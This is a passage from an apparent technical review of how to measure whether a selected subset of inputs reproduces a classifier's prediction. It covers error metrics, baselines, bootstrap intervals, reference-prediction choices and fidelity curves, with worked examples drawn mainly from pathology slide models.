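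A signed or clipped score is defensible for showing that the subset contains enough evidence for the decision, because extra confidence doesn't weaken that claim. Absolute error is better for showing that the subset reproduces the prediction.

### Squared error

Squaring the errors before averaging them gives large errors more weight. In the example, the mean squared error is 0.005 and its square root is 0.071. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) uses this root mean squared error to measure the fidelity of a different kind of explanation, a *surrogate*, which is a simple model that imitates a complicated one. The surrogates in that paper imitate the model near a single input.

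The root mean squared error equals the MAE when all errors have the same size and exceeds it otherwise. Suppose one selector is off by 0.064 in each of five cases, while another is off by 0.32 in one case and exact in the other four. Both have an MAE of 0.064, but their root mean squared errors are 0.064 and 0.143. Which selector is better depends on the use. With a tolerance of 0.05, the first fails in all five cases and the second in only one, but that failure could be serious. A single average can't show this, so it helps to also report the median, the 90th percentile and the largest error.

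Squared error also has a convenient property when the removal rule averages over plausible values. Macdonald, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions*, treat the selected inputs as a compressed version of the full input, as in lossy data compression. They fill the unselected positions with random values m and define the distortion of a subset as

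D(S) = E[½ (f(x) − f(x_S, m))²]

The best explanation of a given quality is then the smallest subset whose distortion stays below a chosen limit. Distortion splits exactly into two parts:

D(S) = ½ (f(x) − E[f(x_S, m)])² + ½ Var[f(x_S, m)]

The first part comes from the error in the average prediction, and the second from the spread of predictions around that average. In the earlier example of the patient with fever, 90% of the plausible completions give a prediction of 0.92 and the rest give 0.44. The distortion is 0.0115, with 0.0012 from the average and 0.0104 from the spread.

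For the earlier patient at 0.50, whose completions split evenly between 0.99 and 0.01, the distortion is 0.12, although the expected prediction is exactly right. MAE reflects this spread only if the absolute error is taken for each completion before averaging, which gives 0.49 for this patient. Averaging the completions first and then taking the absolute error gives 0. A paper that reports an MAE with this removal rule should state which order it used.

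### More than two classes

With three or more classes, the probability of the predicted class can stay the same while the rest of the prediction changes. This can't happen with two classes, because the probability of one determines the probability of the other. Suppose a model gives three tumor subtypes probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 on the full slide, and 0.50, 0.10 and 0.40 on the selected tiles. The signed gap for the predicted class is zero, even though the third subtype now has a higher probability than the second.

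*Total variation* picks this up. It is half the sum of the absolute differences over all classes c:

TV = ½ Σ_c |f_c(x_S) − f_c(x)|

Total variation here is ½ (0 + 0.20 + 0.20) = 0.20, the amount of probability that moved from one class to another. With two classes, it equals the absolute difference in either class's probability, so its average over cases is the MAE. Jung and colleagues use total variation throughout *CHARTER*.

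The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* also covers all classes, but it works with ratios of probabilities:

KL = Σ_c f_c(x) · ln( f_c(x) / f_c(x_S) )

KL divergence is zero when the two predictions agree and has no upper limit. It is infinite if the subset prediction gives a class zero probability and the full-input prediction does not. It penalizes errors near 0 and 1 more heavily than MAE does. A fall from 0.55 to 0.46 gives a KL of 0.016, while an equal fall from 0.99 to 0.90 gives 0.071, over four times as much. Swapping f(x) and f(x_S) changes the result, so a paper has to state the order used.

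KL also needs care with very confident models. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) studies the written reasoning of language models and uses KL to measure how much the answers change when parts of the text are masked. The measure was confounded when the model's answers were nearly deterministic. That setting differs from subset selection, but many image and slide classifiers are also nearly deterministic on most cases.

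### Probability or log-odds

One can also compare the predictions as *log-odds*, ln(p / (1 − p)), the scale on which most classifiers add up evidence before converting it into a probability. A step from 0.99 to 0.999 is only 0.009 in probability but a large change in log-odds (2.31), because the odds rise from 99:1 to 999:1.

The choice between probability and log-odds changes which case looks worst. In the example, case 3 has the largest error in probability, 0.10, but its error in log-odds is 0.40, compared with 0.71 for case 1. The average log-odds error over all five cases is 0.41.

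Log-odds can reveal errors that are hard to see in probabilities when a model is confident. If the full input gives log-odds of 10 and the subset gives 6, the log-odds fall by 40%, but the probability only drops from 0.99995 to 0.9975. For such a model, a low MAE in probability is a poor guide to how much of the evidence the subset contains. But training data often determine very large log-odds poorly, and a few extreme cases can dominate the average. For a reader who sees only probabilities, MAE in probability seems the better main figure, with log-odds as a supplement if most predictions lie near 0 or 1.

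### Pass or fail

Class agreement is the share of cases in which the subset leads to the same predicted class as the full input. It is easy to understand, but it depends heavily on how close the predictions are to the threshold. Case 3 fails because it crosses 0.50, with an error of 0.10. A drop from 0.51 to 0.49 would also fail, with an error of only 0.02, while the drop from 0.92 to 0.55 in the first section's example passes.

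Adding a tolerance rules out such large drops. Jung and colleagues' criterion, with its tolerance of 0.05, passes only cases 4 and 5. Raising the tolerance to 0.08 passes three cases, and raising it to 0.10 passes four. Case 3 still fails at 0.10 because its class changes. Reporting the MAE alongside the pass rate shows whether the failures were near misses.

Some papers use a fixed confidence floor instead. *Are Compact Rationales Free?* counts the tiles needed for the model to predict the correct class with a probability of at least 0.90, and has a variant that uses the model's predicted class instead. Like ReaMIL's threshold, this tests confidence instead of fidelity. In the example, the full inputs give the predicted class probabilities of 0.92, 0.71, 0.55, 0.70 and 0.92. Three of the five are below 0.90, so in those cases a subset could pass only if it failed to reproduce the full-input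 prediction.

### Scores that run the other way

Many papers prefer a score in which 1 is perfect. Qureshi, Noor and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability in action*, compare explanation methods on four public healthcare datasets, from 520 records on early diabetes to 26,284 on Caesarean sections. They define *score fidelity* as the average of

1 − |model's probability − explanation's probability|

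This score is 1 − MAE, or 0.936 in the five-case example. They report it alongside *decision fidelity*, the rate of class agreement, which is 0.80 in the example. Reporting both is good practice. However, 0.936 looks more impressive than an error of 0.064, although it gives the same information.

The study also shows that the meaning of a score depends on how the second probability is produced. Qureshi and colleagues rebuild the model's probability from the explanation, using LIME's surrogate or the sum of the SHAP values for all the features, rather than running the model on a subset. For tree-based models, a variant called TreeSHAP makes that sum exact, so its perfect score follows from the mathematics and does not show that the few features with the highest SHAP values are sufficient.

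Papers also differ in what they call these measures and in whether a high score is good. *Interpretable graph-based models on multimodal biomedical data integration*, a review of models that work on networks, uses "fidelity" for the drop after *removing* the selected parts, where high is good, and "inverse fidelity" for the drop after keeping only those parts, where low is good. *Shapley in Context* (2026), on explanations for financial text, uses "fidelity" for the absolute change after removing the k most important features. Its companion measure removes the k least important features and keeps the rest, so it is the absolute error of a subset prediction.

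It is easy to get the direction wrong. Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026), in *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*, explain models that predict malnutrition levels in Madagascar from 83 features. They replace the k most important features with their averages and compute, apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero,

F_k = 1 − |f(x) − f(x without the top k)| / f(x)

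By the formula, a value of 1 means that the prediction did not change at all, but they interpret a value near 1 as a sign that the removed features matter to the model. Their neural network scores 0.984 when they remove LIME's top three features. They take this as evidence that the three are important, although the prediction moved by only 1.6% of its original value.

Another problem with dividing by f(x) is that the result depends on which class counts as positive. In case 5 of the example, the error of 0.02 is 25% of the positive class's probability (0.08) but about 2% of the negative class's (0.92).

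Ralinirina and colleagues found that one model, XGBoost, scores about 0.620 whether they remove 3 features or 82. They attribute this to the model's overconfidence and conclude that the score can no longer separate good explanations from bad ones. They may be right, but the top three features might instead carry nearly all the evidence, in which case removing more would make no difference and the ranking would be excellent. Removing three features at random would help distinguish these possibilities.

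### What to compare an MAE with

An MAE of 0.064 can be good or bad depending on the model. When a model's outputs barely vary, almost any subset gets a low MAE. Suppose a screening model for a rare disease gives five patients 0.10, 0.11, 0.12, 0.13 and 0.14, and a selector picks inputs so useless that the subset prediction is always 0.12. The MAE is 0.012, less than a fifth of the 0.064 in the main example, even though the subset predictions don't distinguish between the patients.

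The cheapest check is to replace the subset prediction with a constant. The constant with the lowest MAE is the median of the full-input predictions. In the main example the median is 0.55 and the constant's MAE is 0.25, so the subsets remove about 74% of the error:

1 − 0.064 / 0.25 = 0.744

For the screening model, the constant also has an MAE of 0.012, so the score is 0. A selector scores below 0 if its subsets reproduce the predictions less well than a constant would.

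With squared errors and the mean as the constant, this comparison gives R². *ABLE* (2025) uses R² as its fidelity score for surrogates. In the five cases, R² is 0.943, well above the unsquared score of 0.744, because squaring shrinks the ratio of the two errors. The two kinds of score therefore can't be compared across papers.

Beating a constant doesn't show that the *selector* did anything useful. Perhaps any eight tiles from the slide would have done as well, because so many of its tiles look alike. The way to find out is to run the model on random subsets of the same size. DeYoung and colleagues report such a control, averaged over ten random rankings, and it changes how one reads their sufficiency scores (lower is better):

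| Dataset | Attention | LIME | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews | 0.097 | 0.093 | 0.330 |
| FEVER (checking claims) | 0.122 | 0.014 | 0.122 |
| e-SNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 0.583 | 0.389 | 0.487 |

Attention does far better than a random choice of words on movie reviews, no better on FEVER, and worse on e-SNLI, even though its scores on movie reviews and FEVER are similar. On e-SNLI, LIME beats random choice by about 0.10, although its score of 0.389 is much worse than its 0.014 on FEVER.

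A single random subset can score well by chance, so one should draw several per case. *AgroXAI*, a study of plant-disease classifiers, does this in a removal test. For each image and each share of pixels removed, it draws ten random sets of pixels from the leaf and averages the changes in confidence.

The remaining comparison is with an empty input. Carton and colleagues needed it for a model that detects personal attacks in Wikipedia comments, because the model predicts "no attack" by default, even when it receives no text. Annotators had marked no words in one harmless comment, since it contained no attack, and this empty explanation had a sufficiency of 0.971.

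To correct for such defaults, Carton and colleagues compute the *null difference*, which is the drop in the predicted class's probability when the model goes from the full input to an empty one. They then rescale sufficiency so that the empty input gets 0 and a perfect subset gets 1:

NormSuff = (Suff(S) − Suff(empty)) / (1 − Suff(empty))

For example, suppose a model assigns its predicted class a probability of 0.97 on the full input and 0.955 on the subset. Sufficiency is then 0.985. If the probability on the empty input is 0.50, normalized sufficiency is 0.455 / 0.47, or 0.97. If it is 0.94, normalized sufficiency is 0.015 / 0.03, or 0.50, because the subset recovers half of the difference in probability between the empty and full inputs.

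On the Wikipedia comments, the explanations for "no attack" looked more sufficient than those for "attack" before normalization. After normalization with RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, the "no attack" explanations were barely more informative than an empty input.

Normalization becomes unstable when the null difference is small. If the difference is 0.002, an error of 0.001 in the subset prediction changes the score by 0.5, and if it is zero, the score is undefined. Researchers should therefore report how many cases they excluded for this reason. The out-of-distribution problem is also most extreme for an empty input.

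Carton and colleagues also found that the same human-marked passages were less sufficient for RoBERTa than for logistic regression or random forests on five of six datasets, although RoBERTa was generally the most accurate model. A likely reason is that a less accurate model tends to give less extreme probabilities, which can drop less when the model sees only the marked passage. Raw scores from different models should not go into the same ranking without one of these baselines.

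### Differences between groups

A low average can also hide a group of cases with poor explanations. If the MAE is 0.03 on 80 slides from one hospital and 0.13 on 20 slides from another, the overall MAE is 0.05, which overstates the error at the first hospital and greatly understates it at the second.

Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, examined such differences in data from finance, health care, college admissions and the US justice system. Their subject was surrogates, which imitate the original model on all the inputs, so their figures don't carry over to subsets. Their two measures do:

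- The *maximum gap from the average* is the difference between the overall fidelity and that of the worst-served group. For the two hospitals it is 0.13 − 0.05 = 0.08.
- The *mean gap among subgroups* is the average absolute difference over all pairs of groups. With only two hospitals it is 0.13 − 0.03 = 0.10.

Fidelity differed by up to 7% between subgroups and was up to 21% below the average for disadvantaged groups. Rebalancing or reweighting the groups when training the surrogates reduced the gaps in some settings but did not eliminate them. In a simulation of people using explanations to make decisions, larger fidelity gaps led to larger differences in decision accuracy between groups.

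Subset predictions can misstate the difference between groups even when the MAE is the same for each group. Suppose the full-input predictions average 0.60 for men and 0.40 for women. If the subset prediction is 0.05 too low for every man and 0.05 too high for every woman, the MAE is 0.05 in both groups, but the difference between the averages shrinks from 0.20 to 0.10. An auditor who saw only the subset predictions would underestimate the model's disparity by half.

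Balagopalan and colleagues prove that, in general, the change in this difference equals the difference between the groups' mean signed errors. In the example, these errors are −0.05 and +0.05, which differ by 0.10. Although the signed gap is unhelpful for individual cases, it is the right one to report here, next to the MAE for each group.

### How certain the number is

Evaluation sets in pathology are often small, so two selectors' scores can differ by chance. The *bootstrap* is a common way to estimate this uncertainty. It draws many new samples from the evaluation cases, with replacement, and recomputes the score on each.

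The important decision is what to draw. One of Jung and colleagues' lung cancer validation sets has 98 slides from 95 patients, and they ran five trained copies of each model on it. That makes 490 results per method, but slides from the same patient resemble each other, and five models tested on one slide are not five patients. Treating all 490 as independent would make the interval much too narrow. Jung and colleagues proceed like this:

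1. Average all the results for each patient.
2. Draw 95 patients at random, with repetition.
3. Compute both methods' pass rates on those patients, and the difference between them.
4. Repeat this 2,000 times. The middle 95% of the differences is the interval.

For text, the equivalent unit is often the document. MultiRC, one of the *ERASER* datasets, pairs each passage with several questions and candidate answers, so the unit to resample is the passage.

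Using the same patients for both methods in step 3 removes the variation that comes from some slides being harder for every method, but the intervals are still wide. Jung and colleagues compared two ways of narrowing a slide down to 1,024 tiles, by the strength of the tiles' features or at random, before keeping 32 of them at random. With a model called CLAM, narrowing by strength had a pass rate 5.2 percentage points lower than narrowing at random, but the interval runs from 11.4 points lower to 0.3 points higher, so 95 patients were too few to establish a difference. With another model, MaxMIL, narrowing by strength had a pass rate 8.2 points higher, with an interval from 4.4 to 12.2, so the same number of patients was enough.

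A paired comparison needs cases that both methods explained. *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (2026), which compares explanation methods on whole slides, computes its paired differences only on such slides. If one method tends to fail on difficult slides, the comparison covers mostly easy ones, so the number of excluded slides should be reported with the result.

The number of resamples matters too. Ralinirina and colleagues give 95% intervals from only ten bootstrap samples of 30 test cases, and some of these intervals are just 0.002 wide. Ten values are too few to estimate the outer 2.5% on either side, so the intervals probably understate the uncertainty.

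Resampling patients also leaves out variation from training. Carton and colleagues tracked RoBERTa over successive passes through its training data and found that its accuracy settled after the first pass, but its normalized sufficiency kept fluctuating considerably. A fidelity score from a single trained model may therefore change noticeably after retraining, even if the model's accuracy does not.

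## Choosing the prediction to be reproduced

Every fidelity score compares the subset prediction with a *reference prediction*. So far this has mostly been f(x), the model's own probability on the full input. Some papers instead use the true class, the output of a stand-in model, or the model's output on a shortlist of inputs made before the final selection. The same subset can score well against one reference and badly against another.

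Suppose a slide shows squamous cell carcinoma, but the model gives that class only 0.30 and gives adenocarcinoma, the only other class, 0.70. Three subsets of its tiles produce these results (lower is better in the last three columns):

| Subset | Probability of squamous | Distance from full-input prediction | Drop in predicted class | Loss against true label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.31 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.17 |
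| B | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.08 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 3.00 |

The loss here is −ln of the true class's probability. A different subset ranks first on each of the three scores. Subset A reproduces the model's prediction, which is wrong. Subset C does best on the signed drop because it makes the model more confident in that wrong prediction. Subset B has the lowest loss because it leads the model to the right diagnosis, but the model gave a different diagnosis for the slide, so B explains the model's prediction very poorly.

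### Predicted class or true class

*Explaining by Removing* (2020), which fits 26 explanation methods into one framework, separates these choices with formulas. With ℓ for a loss function and y for the true label, a method can track

- the prediction itself, f(x_S), usually for one class of interest;
- the loss against the label, ℓ(f(x_S), y);
- the loss against the model's full output, ℓ(f(x_S), f(x)).

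Only the loss against f(x) measures fidelity directly. The loss against the label is useful for a different purpose, finding which inputs make the model more or less correct.

Tracking the prediction requires choosing a class. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* takes the class the model predicts on the full input and holds it fixed for all other inputs. If the class were instead chosen anew for each input, a changed diagnosis could go undetected. For example, if the model gives adenocarcinoma a probability of 0.70 on the full slide and squamous 0.70 on a subset, the probability of "the predicted class" is 0.70 both times.

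Papers on graph models, which make predictions from networks such as molecules, use the term "fidelity" for measures based on different classes. *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2020), a survey, uses the model's original prediction, while *GInX-Eval* (2023) uses the true label. The choice doesn't affect absolute differences when there are two classes, but it can matter a lot when there are three. If the full input gives the true class 0.20 and the others 0.70 and 0.10, and the subset gives 0.20, 0.10 and 0.70, the true class's probability doesn't change, but the total variation is 0.60.

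*RAW-Explainer* (2025) explains models that fill in missing facts by ranking candidate answers. It distinguishes "phenomenon-focused" explanations, which support the true label, from "model-focused" ones, which account for the model's behavior, and evaluates both. But its model-focused measure depends on the rank of the *true* answer, so it does not change if that answer stays in fifth place while a different wrong answer moves into first.

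True-class scoring distorts measured fidelity most when it is combined with a confidence threshold. Suppose two models are always at least 90% confident in their predictions, and a selector reproduces every prediction of both exactly. One model is right on 95% of slides and the other on 80%. If a subset passes when the model assigns the true class a probability of at least 0.90 from that subset, the pass rates are 95% and 80%, even though fidelity is perfect for both models.

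*Are Compact Rationales Free?* scores its main results on the true class but also rescores some on the predicted class. With two classes, rescoring needs no new model runs, since one can replace the saved probability p with 1 − p on every misclassified slide. The figures below show the share of slides on which a transformer model, TransMIL, reaches 0.90 from at most 256 top-ranked tiles. The tiles come either from a ranking based on the model's internal representations or from a trained selector, FOCI.

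| Slides | Ranking | True class | Predicted class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung | Model's own | 91.7% | 98.4% |
| Lung | FOCI | 90.1% | 95.1% |
| Breast | Model's own | 84.5% | 93.4% |
| Breast | FOCI | 85.7% | 92.8% |
| Prostate | Model's own | 93.4% | 96.6% |
| Prostate | FOCI | 92.0% | 94.0% |

Every figure rises because the subset no longer has to produce the correct diagnosis. On the breast slides, FOCI is ahead by one measure and behind by the other, but both differences are smaller than the variation between training runs. Both ways of scoring support the paper's main finding that, on the slides that reach 0.90, FOCI needs fewer tiles on average in all three datasets.

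When a model misclassifies an input, explaining the true class can be useful, for example to find evidence for the right answer that the model underused. *PhaseWin* (2026), which searches for the image regions behind a classifier's output, tests this separately from explaining the wrong prediction. All the methods it compares score lower when the target is the true class. This is expected because the model responded only weakly to that class, and it doesn't mean the explanations got worse.

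A simple precaution is to report fidelity separately for correct and incorrect predictions. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) does this for models that answer questions about images. Its test adds the top-ranked inputs first and gives higher scores when the output recovers faster. On one benchmark, its method scores 0.603 on correctly answered questions and 0.591 on the others, so its explanations are about as good for wrong answers as for right ones. A pooled average couldn't have shown this. "Fidelity per class" also needs a definition, because the reference class can be either the true label or the model's prediction, as *Unifying VXAI* (2025) notes in its review of evaluation methods.

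### The output of a stand-in

With a stand-in model F, the reference can be either the original model's output f(x) or the stand-in's output F(x) when every input is present. Ideally these are equal. *Explaining by Removing* makes F(x) = f(x) part of its definition of a *subset extension*, but a trained stand-in only approximates this.

Suppose the original model predicts 0.92 on the full input, while the stand-in predicts 0.84 on the full input and 0.85 on the subset. The error is 0.01 against the stand-in's full-input prediction, which measures fidelity to the stand-in, and 0.07 against the original's. The 0.07 is the relevant figure for the original model, though it includes the stand-in's error as well as the subset's.

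Some researchers explain an open language model as a proxy for a commercial one whose internals they can't inspect. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) tests this practice and finds that different inputs can matter to two models even when their predictions agree or their internal mechanisms are similar. This counts against an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg found behind many faithfulness tests, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason the same way. It also fits the earlier CIFAR-10 result, where pixels sufficient for one network were not sufficient for another. A subset that reproduces the proxy's prediction therefore needs to be tested on the commercial model too, and that test usually requires access only to the model's outputs.

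### The prediction from a shortlist

Some methods shortlist a slide's tiles before selecting among them. *Are Compact Rationales Free?* keeps at most 1,024 tiles per slide, those whose feature vectors have the largest L2 norm (length). The "full bag" in its test of selected tiles contains only this shortlist. For a slide with 6,000 tiles, the reference prediction is therefore based on only about a sixth of the tiles.

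The same five researchers examined the consequences in *CHARTER*. Jung and colleagues describe the process as X → C → S: a slide X, a candidate pool C and a final subset S. One frozen model f, whose parameters stay the same throughout, gives three predictions:

- q0 = f(X), from the full slide;
- qC = f(C), from the pool;
- p = f(S), from the final subset.

Scoring p against qC when the aim is to explain q0 answers a different question, and Jung and colleagues call this *reference substitution*. They don't regard qC as wrong in itself. If a hospital's software always shortlists tiles before running the model, doctors see qC, so it is the right prediction to reproduce. But using qC is a problem when a study compares two ways of shortlisting, because each then has its own reference. A shortlist that badly distorts the model's prediction is not penalized if the final subset reproduces the distorted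 prediction.

How much can the substitution change a score? For any distance D that obeys the triangle inequality, such as total variation, a detour through a third point is never shorter than the direct route:

D(p, qC) ≤ D(p, q0) + D(q0, qC)

D(p, q0) ≤ D(p, qC) + D(q0, qC)

Moving the error terms to the left in both lines gives

|D(p, qC) − D(p, q0)| ≤ D(q0, qC)

So the error can change by at most the distance that shortlisting moved the prediction. Suppose the full slide gives 0.92 and the pool gives 0.78, a shift of 0.14:

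| Subset prediction | Error against slide | Error against pool | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| 0.91 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 0.70 | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.14 |

With a tolerance of 0.05, a subset that gives a prediction of 0.80 matches only the pool's prediction, and one that gives 0.91 matches only the slide's. Scoring against the pool can therefore accept a subset that fails to reproduce the slide's prediction, or reject one that reproduces it.

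Computing the shift takes one model run on the slide and one on the pool, and the resulting bound covers every subset that any selector might pick from that pool. The bound doesn't hold for squared error or KL divergence, because both violate the triangle inequality. For the subset at 0.70, the squared errors are 0.0484 and 0.0064, which differ by 0.042, more than twice the squared shift of 0.0196.

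Jung and colleagues also derive a condition under which a subset's pass or fail result can't change. The shift must be smaller than half the gap between the two highest class probabilities in q0, so that the predicted class stays the same, and smaller than the distance between the error against the pool and the tolerance. If the slide gives 0.92, the pool 0.90 and the subset 0.89, the shift is 0.02 and the error against the pool is 0.01, which is 0.04 below the tolerance. The subset must then also pass against the slide, where its error is 0.03. When the condition isn't met, the result may change.

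### Does the winner change?

Jung and colleagues' main experiment compares the two shortlists of 1,024 tiles mentioned earlier, one with the largest feature norms and one chosen at random. They keep 32 random tiles from each shortlist, so the result doesn't depend on the skill of any particular selector. A subset passes if its prediction has the same class as the reference and is within 0.05 of it.

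They ran this on 15 pairs of task and model, with five trained copies of each model:

- telling two lung cancer subtypes apart (nine models, 95 patients);
- predicting from a lung adenocarcinoma slide whether the tumor has a mutation in the gene TP53 (three models, 67 patients);
- predicting microsatellite instability, a defect in DNA repair, in colorectal cancer (three models, 81 patients).

For each pair, they subtracted the random shortlist's pass rate from the norm shortlist's, once with q0 as the reference and once with each pool's own qC. They counted a shortlist as the winner only if the gap was larger than 0.05 and its 95% interval from the patient bootstrap excluded zero. Switching from q0 to qC changed the winner in 4 of the 15 comparisons and left it the same in 2. The other 9 were undetermined.

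These are the four reversals, with 95% intervals in parentheses. A positive gap favors the norm shortlist:

| Task and model | Gap against full slide | Gap against own pool |
|---|---|---|
| TP53, ABMIL | −0.188 (−0.26 to −0.11) | 0.194 (0.12 to 0.27) |
| TP53, ACMIL | −0.328 (−0.39 to −0.26) | 0.108 (0.03 to 0.19) |
| Lung subtype, ACMIL | −0.123 (−0.18 to −0.07) | 0.066 (0.02 to 0.12) |
| Lung subtype, MeanMIL | −0.138 (−0.19 to −0.09) | 0.105 (0.06 to 0.15) |

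In the TP53 task with ABMIL, a model that weights tiles by attention, the norm shortlist goes from 19 percentage points behind to 19 ahead, even though the tiles, the model and the subset predictions are the same in both columns.

The shifts explain most of this. In the TP53 task, shortlisting by norm moved the prediction by 0.16 to 0.23 on average, depending on the model, while random shortlisting moved it by only 0.02 to 0.03. Changing the reference from q0 to qC raised the norm shortlist's pass rate by 16 to 45 percentage points and the random shortlist's by less than 2. This is probably because 1,024 random tiles are a fair sample of the slide, while the tiles with the largest norms overrepresent certain kinds of tissue. Thirty-two random tiles from the norm shortlist then reproduce the shortlist's prediction quite well, but that prediction differs from the whole slide's.

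The count of four depends on the cutoff of 0.05. With no minimum gap there are six reversals, and with a minimum of 0.10 there are three. If the entire interval has to lie beyond 0.05, only two remain (ABMIL on TP53 and MeanMIL on lung subtypes). ABMIL on lung subtypes is not in the main count because its gap went from −0.123 to 0.0495, just below the cutoff.

The choice of reference can affect the gap even when the verdict is "undetermined". In 11 of the 15 comparisons, the interval for the *change* in the gap excludes zero, always in favor of the norm shortlist. In a wider set of experiments, the size of the change was only loosely related to the verdict. For MeanMIL on the colorectal task, the gap changed by 0.203 with one pretrained tile encoder and the winner reversed. With another encoder, the gap changed by 0.257, but the comparison was undetermined.

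Few people would explain a prediction with 32 randomly chosen tiles, although random selection is a clean control. Jung and colleagues therefore repeated four of the lung subtype comparisons with rankings taken from the models themselves, such as attention scores, and kept the 32 highest-ranked tiles in each pool. None of the four comparisons reversed when the reference changed. The ACMIL comparison, which had reversed with random tiles, now favored the norm shortlist under both references. The shortlist's lead still grew from 0.074 to 0.243 between the two references, and the change was also clearly above zero for ABMIL and CLAM.

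This is only partly reassuring about reversals. The four comparisons don't include the TP53 task, where shortlisting changed the predictions most, so it is unclear whether those two reversals would persist under a realistic ranking. Jung and colleagues say that their study shows the effect exists and can matter in controlled settings, not how common it is in published work. They also don't claim that the models' own rankings are correct, or that reproducing a model's prediction makes the selected tiles clinically valid.

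### What to report

A paper should first state which model's prediction is to be reproduced, for which class, and computed on which inputs. If the target is the full-slide prediction, q0, Jung and colleagues recommend reporting fidelity to it as the main result and fidelity to the shortlist prediction, qC, separately. They also ask for the average shift D(q0, qC) for every shortlist, because without it a reader can't tell whether the shortlist preserved the prediction or changed it before the selector started.

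A paper that ranks methods should report the gap between them under both references, the change in that gap with its interval, and whether the winner stays the same. If the claim is meant to hold for several ways of ranking tiles, the paper has to check each of them. Publishing q0, qC, p and the true label for every slide would let readers do most of this analysis themselves, including separating correct from incorrect predictions.

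## How fidelity changes with the size of the subset

A selector that does well with eight tiles may do badly with four, so a score at a single size describes it incompletely. To cover all sizes, one draws a *fidelity curve*:

1. Rank the inputs of a case with the selector.
2. Run the model on the top k inputs alone.
3. Record the probability, or its gap from the full-input prediction.
4. Repeat with a larger k, up to some limit, and average over cases.

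According to *Are Compact Rationales Free?*, computing a whole curve with the transformer model TransMIL took 127 milliseconds per slide, compared with 1.4 milliseconds for an ordinary prediction. This is fast enough to compute a curve for every slide in a test set.

The curve below is for a made-up slide with 100 tiles. The model gives the correct class a probability of 0.92 on the full slide.

| Tiles kept | Probability | Drop from 0.92 |
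|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 0.95 | −0.03 |
| 20 | 0.88 | 0.04 |
| 50 | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 0.92 | 0.00 |

### Reducing the curve to one number

DeYoung and colleagues, in *ERASER*, average the drop over five sizes. With S_q for the top q percent of the inputs,

average sufficiency = (1/5) Σ [f(x) − f(x_{S_q})], for q = 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50

In the example, the average gap is 0.47 / 5 = 0.094. The overshoot at 10 tiles lowers the average in the selector's favor, and with absolute gaps it would be 0.106. The five sizes suit short texts better than slides, because one percent is one word of a 100-word review but 60 tiles of a 6,000-tile slide. If eight tiles are enough to reproduce the prediction, all five sizes are too large to show how fidelity changes up to that point.

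The *insertion area* is the area under the probability curve, with the share of inputs kept, ρ, on the horizontal axis. Between neighboring points one draws a straight line:

insertion area = Σ_j ½ (p_j + p_{j+1}) · (ρ_{j+1} − ρ_j)

The area in the example is 0.891. More than half of that, 0.455, comes from subsets of 50 to 100 tiles, which nobody would use as explanations. If the selector's first five tiles were useless and left the probability at 0.50, the area would fall only to 0.875.

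Pathology papers call a similar quantity the *area under the K-curve* (AUKC), but some compute it differently. In *ReaMIL*, Jung and colleagues integrate over the whole slide, so their AUKC is an insertion area. *Are Compact Rationales Free?* stops at the largest number of tiles tested and divides the area by the fraction of the slide those tiles make up. If the example stops at 20 tiles, the area from the first tile onward is 0.163, and dividing by 0.20 gives 0.816. On lung slides, the AUKC of TransMIL's own ranking rises from 0.829 with a limit of 32 tiles to 0.890 with a limit of 256.

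Both areas measure how high the probabilities are rather than how closely they match the full-slide prediction. A model that gives 0.60 on the full slide and on every subset has perfect fidelity but an area of only 0.60. Plotting the absolute gap between the subset and full-slide predictions avoids this problem. The area under that curve is 0.034 in the example, and it would be 0 for a selector that reproduced the prediction at every subset size.

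The remaining pathology measures use a threshold κ (kappa), usually 0.90. *Minimum sufficient K* (MSK) is the smallest number of top-ranked tiles at which the probability p(K) of the correct class gets there, and *Reach* is the share of slides on which this ever happens within the limit K_max:

MSK(κ) = min { K ≤ K_max : p(K) ≥ κ }

Reach(κ) = (number of slides for which MSK(κ) exists) / (number of slides)

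The example has an MSK of 10, but the true value could be from 6 to 10 because the curve skips sizes 6 to 9. Replacing the condition with |f(x_S) − f(x)| ≤ 0.05 measures fidelity instead of confidence, and again gives 10.

### Why MSK needs Reach next to it

Slides that never reach the threshold have no MSK, so the average excludes them. Suppose method A needs 4 tiles on each of nine slides and 60 on a tenth, for a mean MSK of 9.6. Method B needs 5 tiles on each of the same nine slides and never reaches the threshold on the tenth, so its mean of 5.0 looks almost twice as good even though B is worse on every slide.

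The same problem occurs in real results. *Are Compact Rationales Free?* trains FOCI with several objectives and then removes them one at a time. On lung slides, the complete version has an MSK of 3.2 tiles and a Reach of 90%. Without the objective that rewards sufficiency, MSK falls to 1.5 tiles, but Reach falls to 34%, so the lower MSK does not show an improvement.

The threshold has a similar effect. FOCI's average MSK on the lung slides falls from 3.8 to 3.0 when the threshold rises from 0.80 to 0.95, even though a stricter threshold can never require fewer tiles for any one slide and ranking. The average falls because Reach drops from 94% to 76%, and the slides excluded from the average are the hard ones.

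The limit on subset size, K_max, can also change the measured fidelity. Lowering it from 256 tiles to 32 reduces the MSK of TransMIL's own ranking on the same prostate slides from 16.5 to 3.1, and its Reach from 93% to 81%.

The *ReaMIL* paper reports average MSKs of 8.2 tiles for lung slides, 16.0 for breast and 7.2 for prostate, but it does not report Reach. Without Reach, it is unclear how many slides these averages cover, and they are not comparable with MSKs from a paper that used a different limit.

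Reporting both numbers is the minimum. A median over *all* slides, counting every failure as larger than the limit, would be better. In the toy comparison, the medians are 4 for A and 5 for B, which ranks them correctly. This median works as long as more than half of the slides reach the threshold.

### Why more inputs can mean lower fidelity

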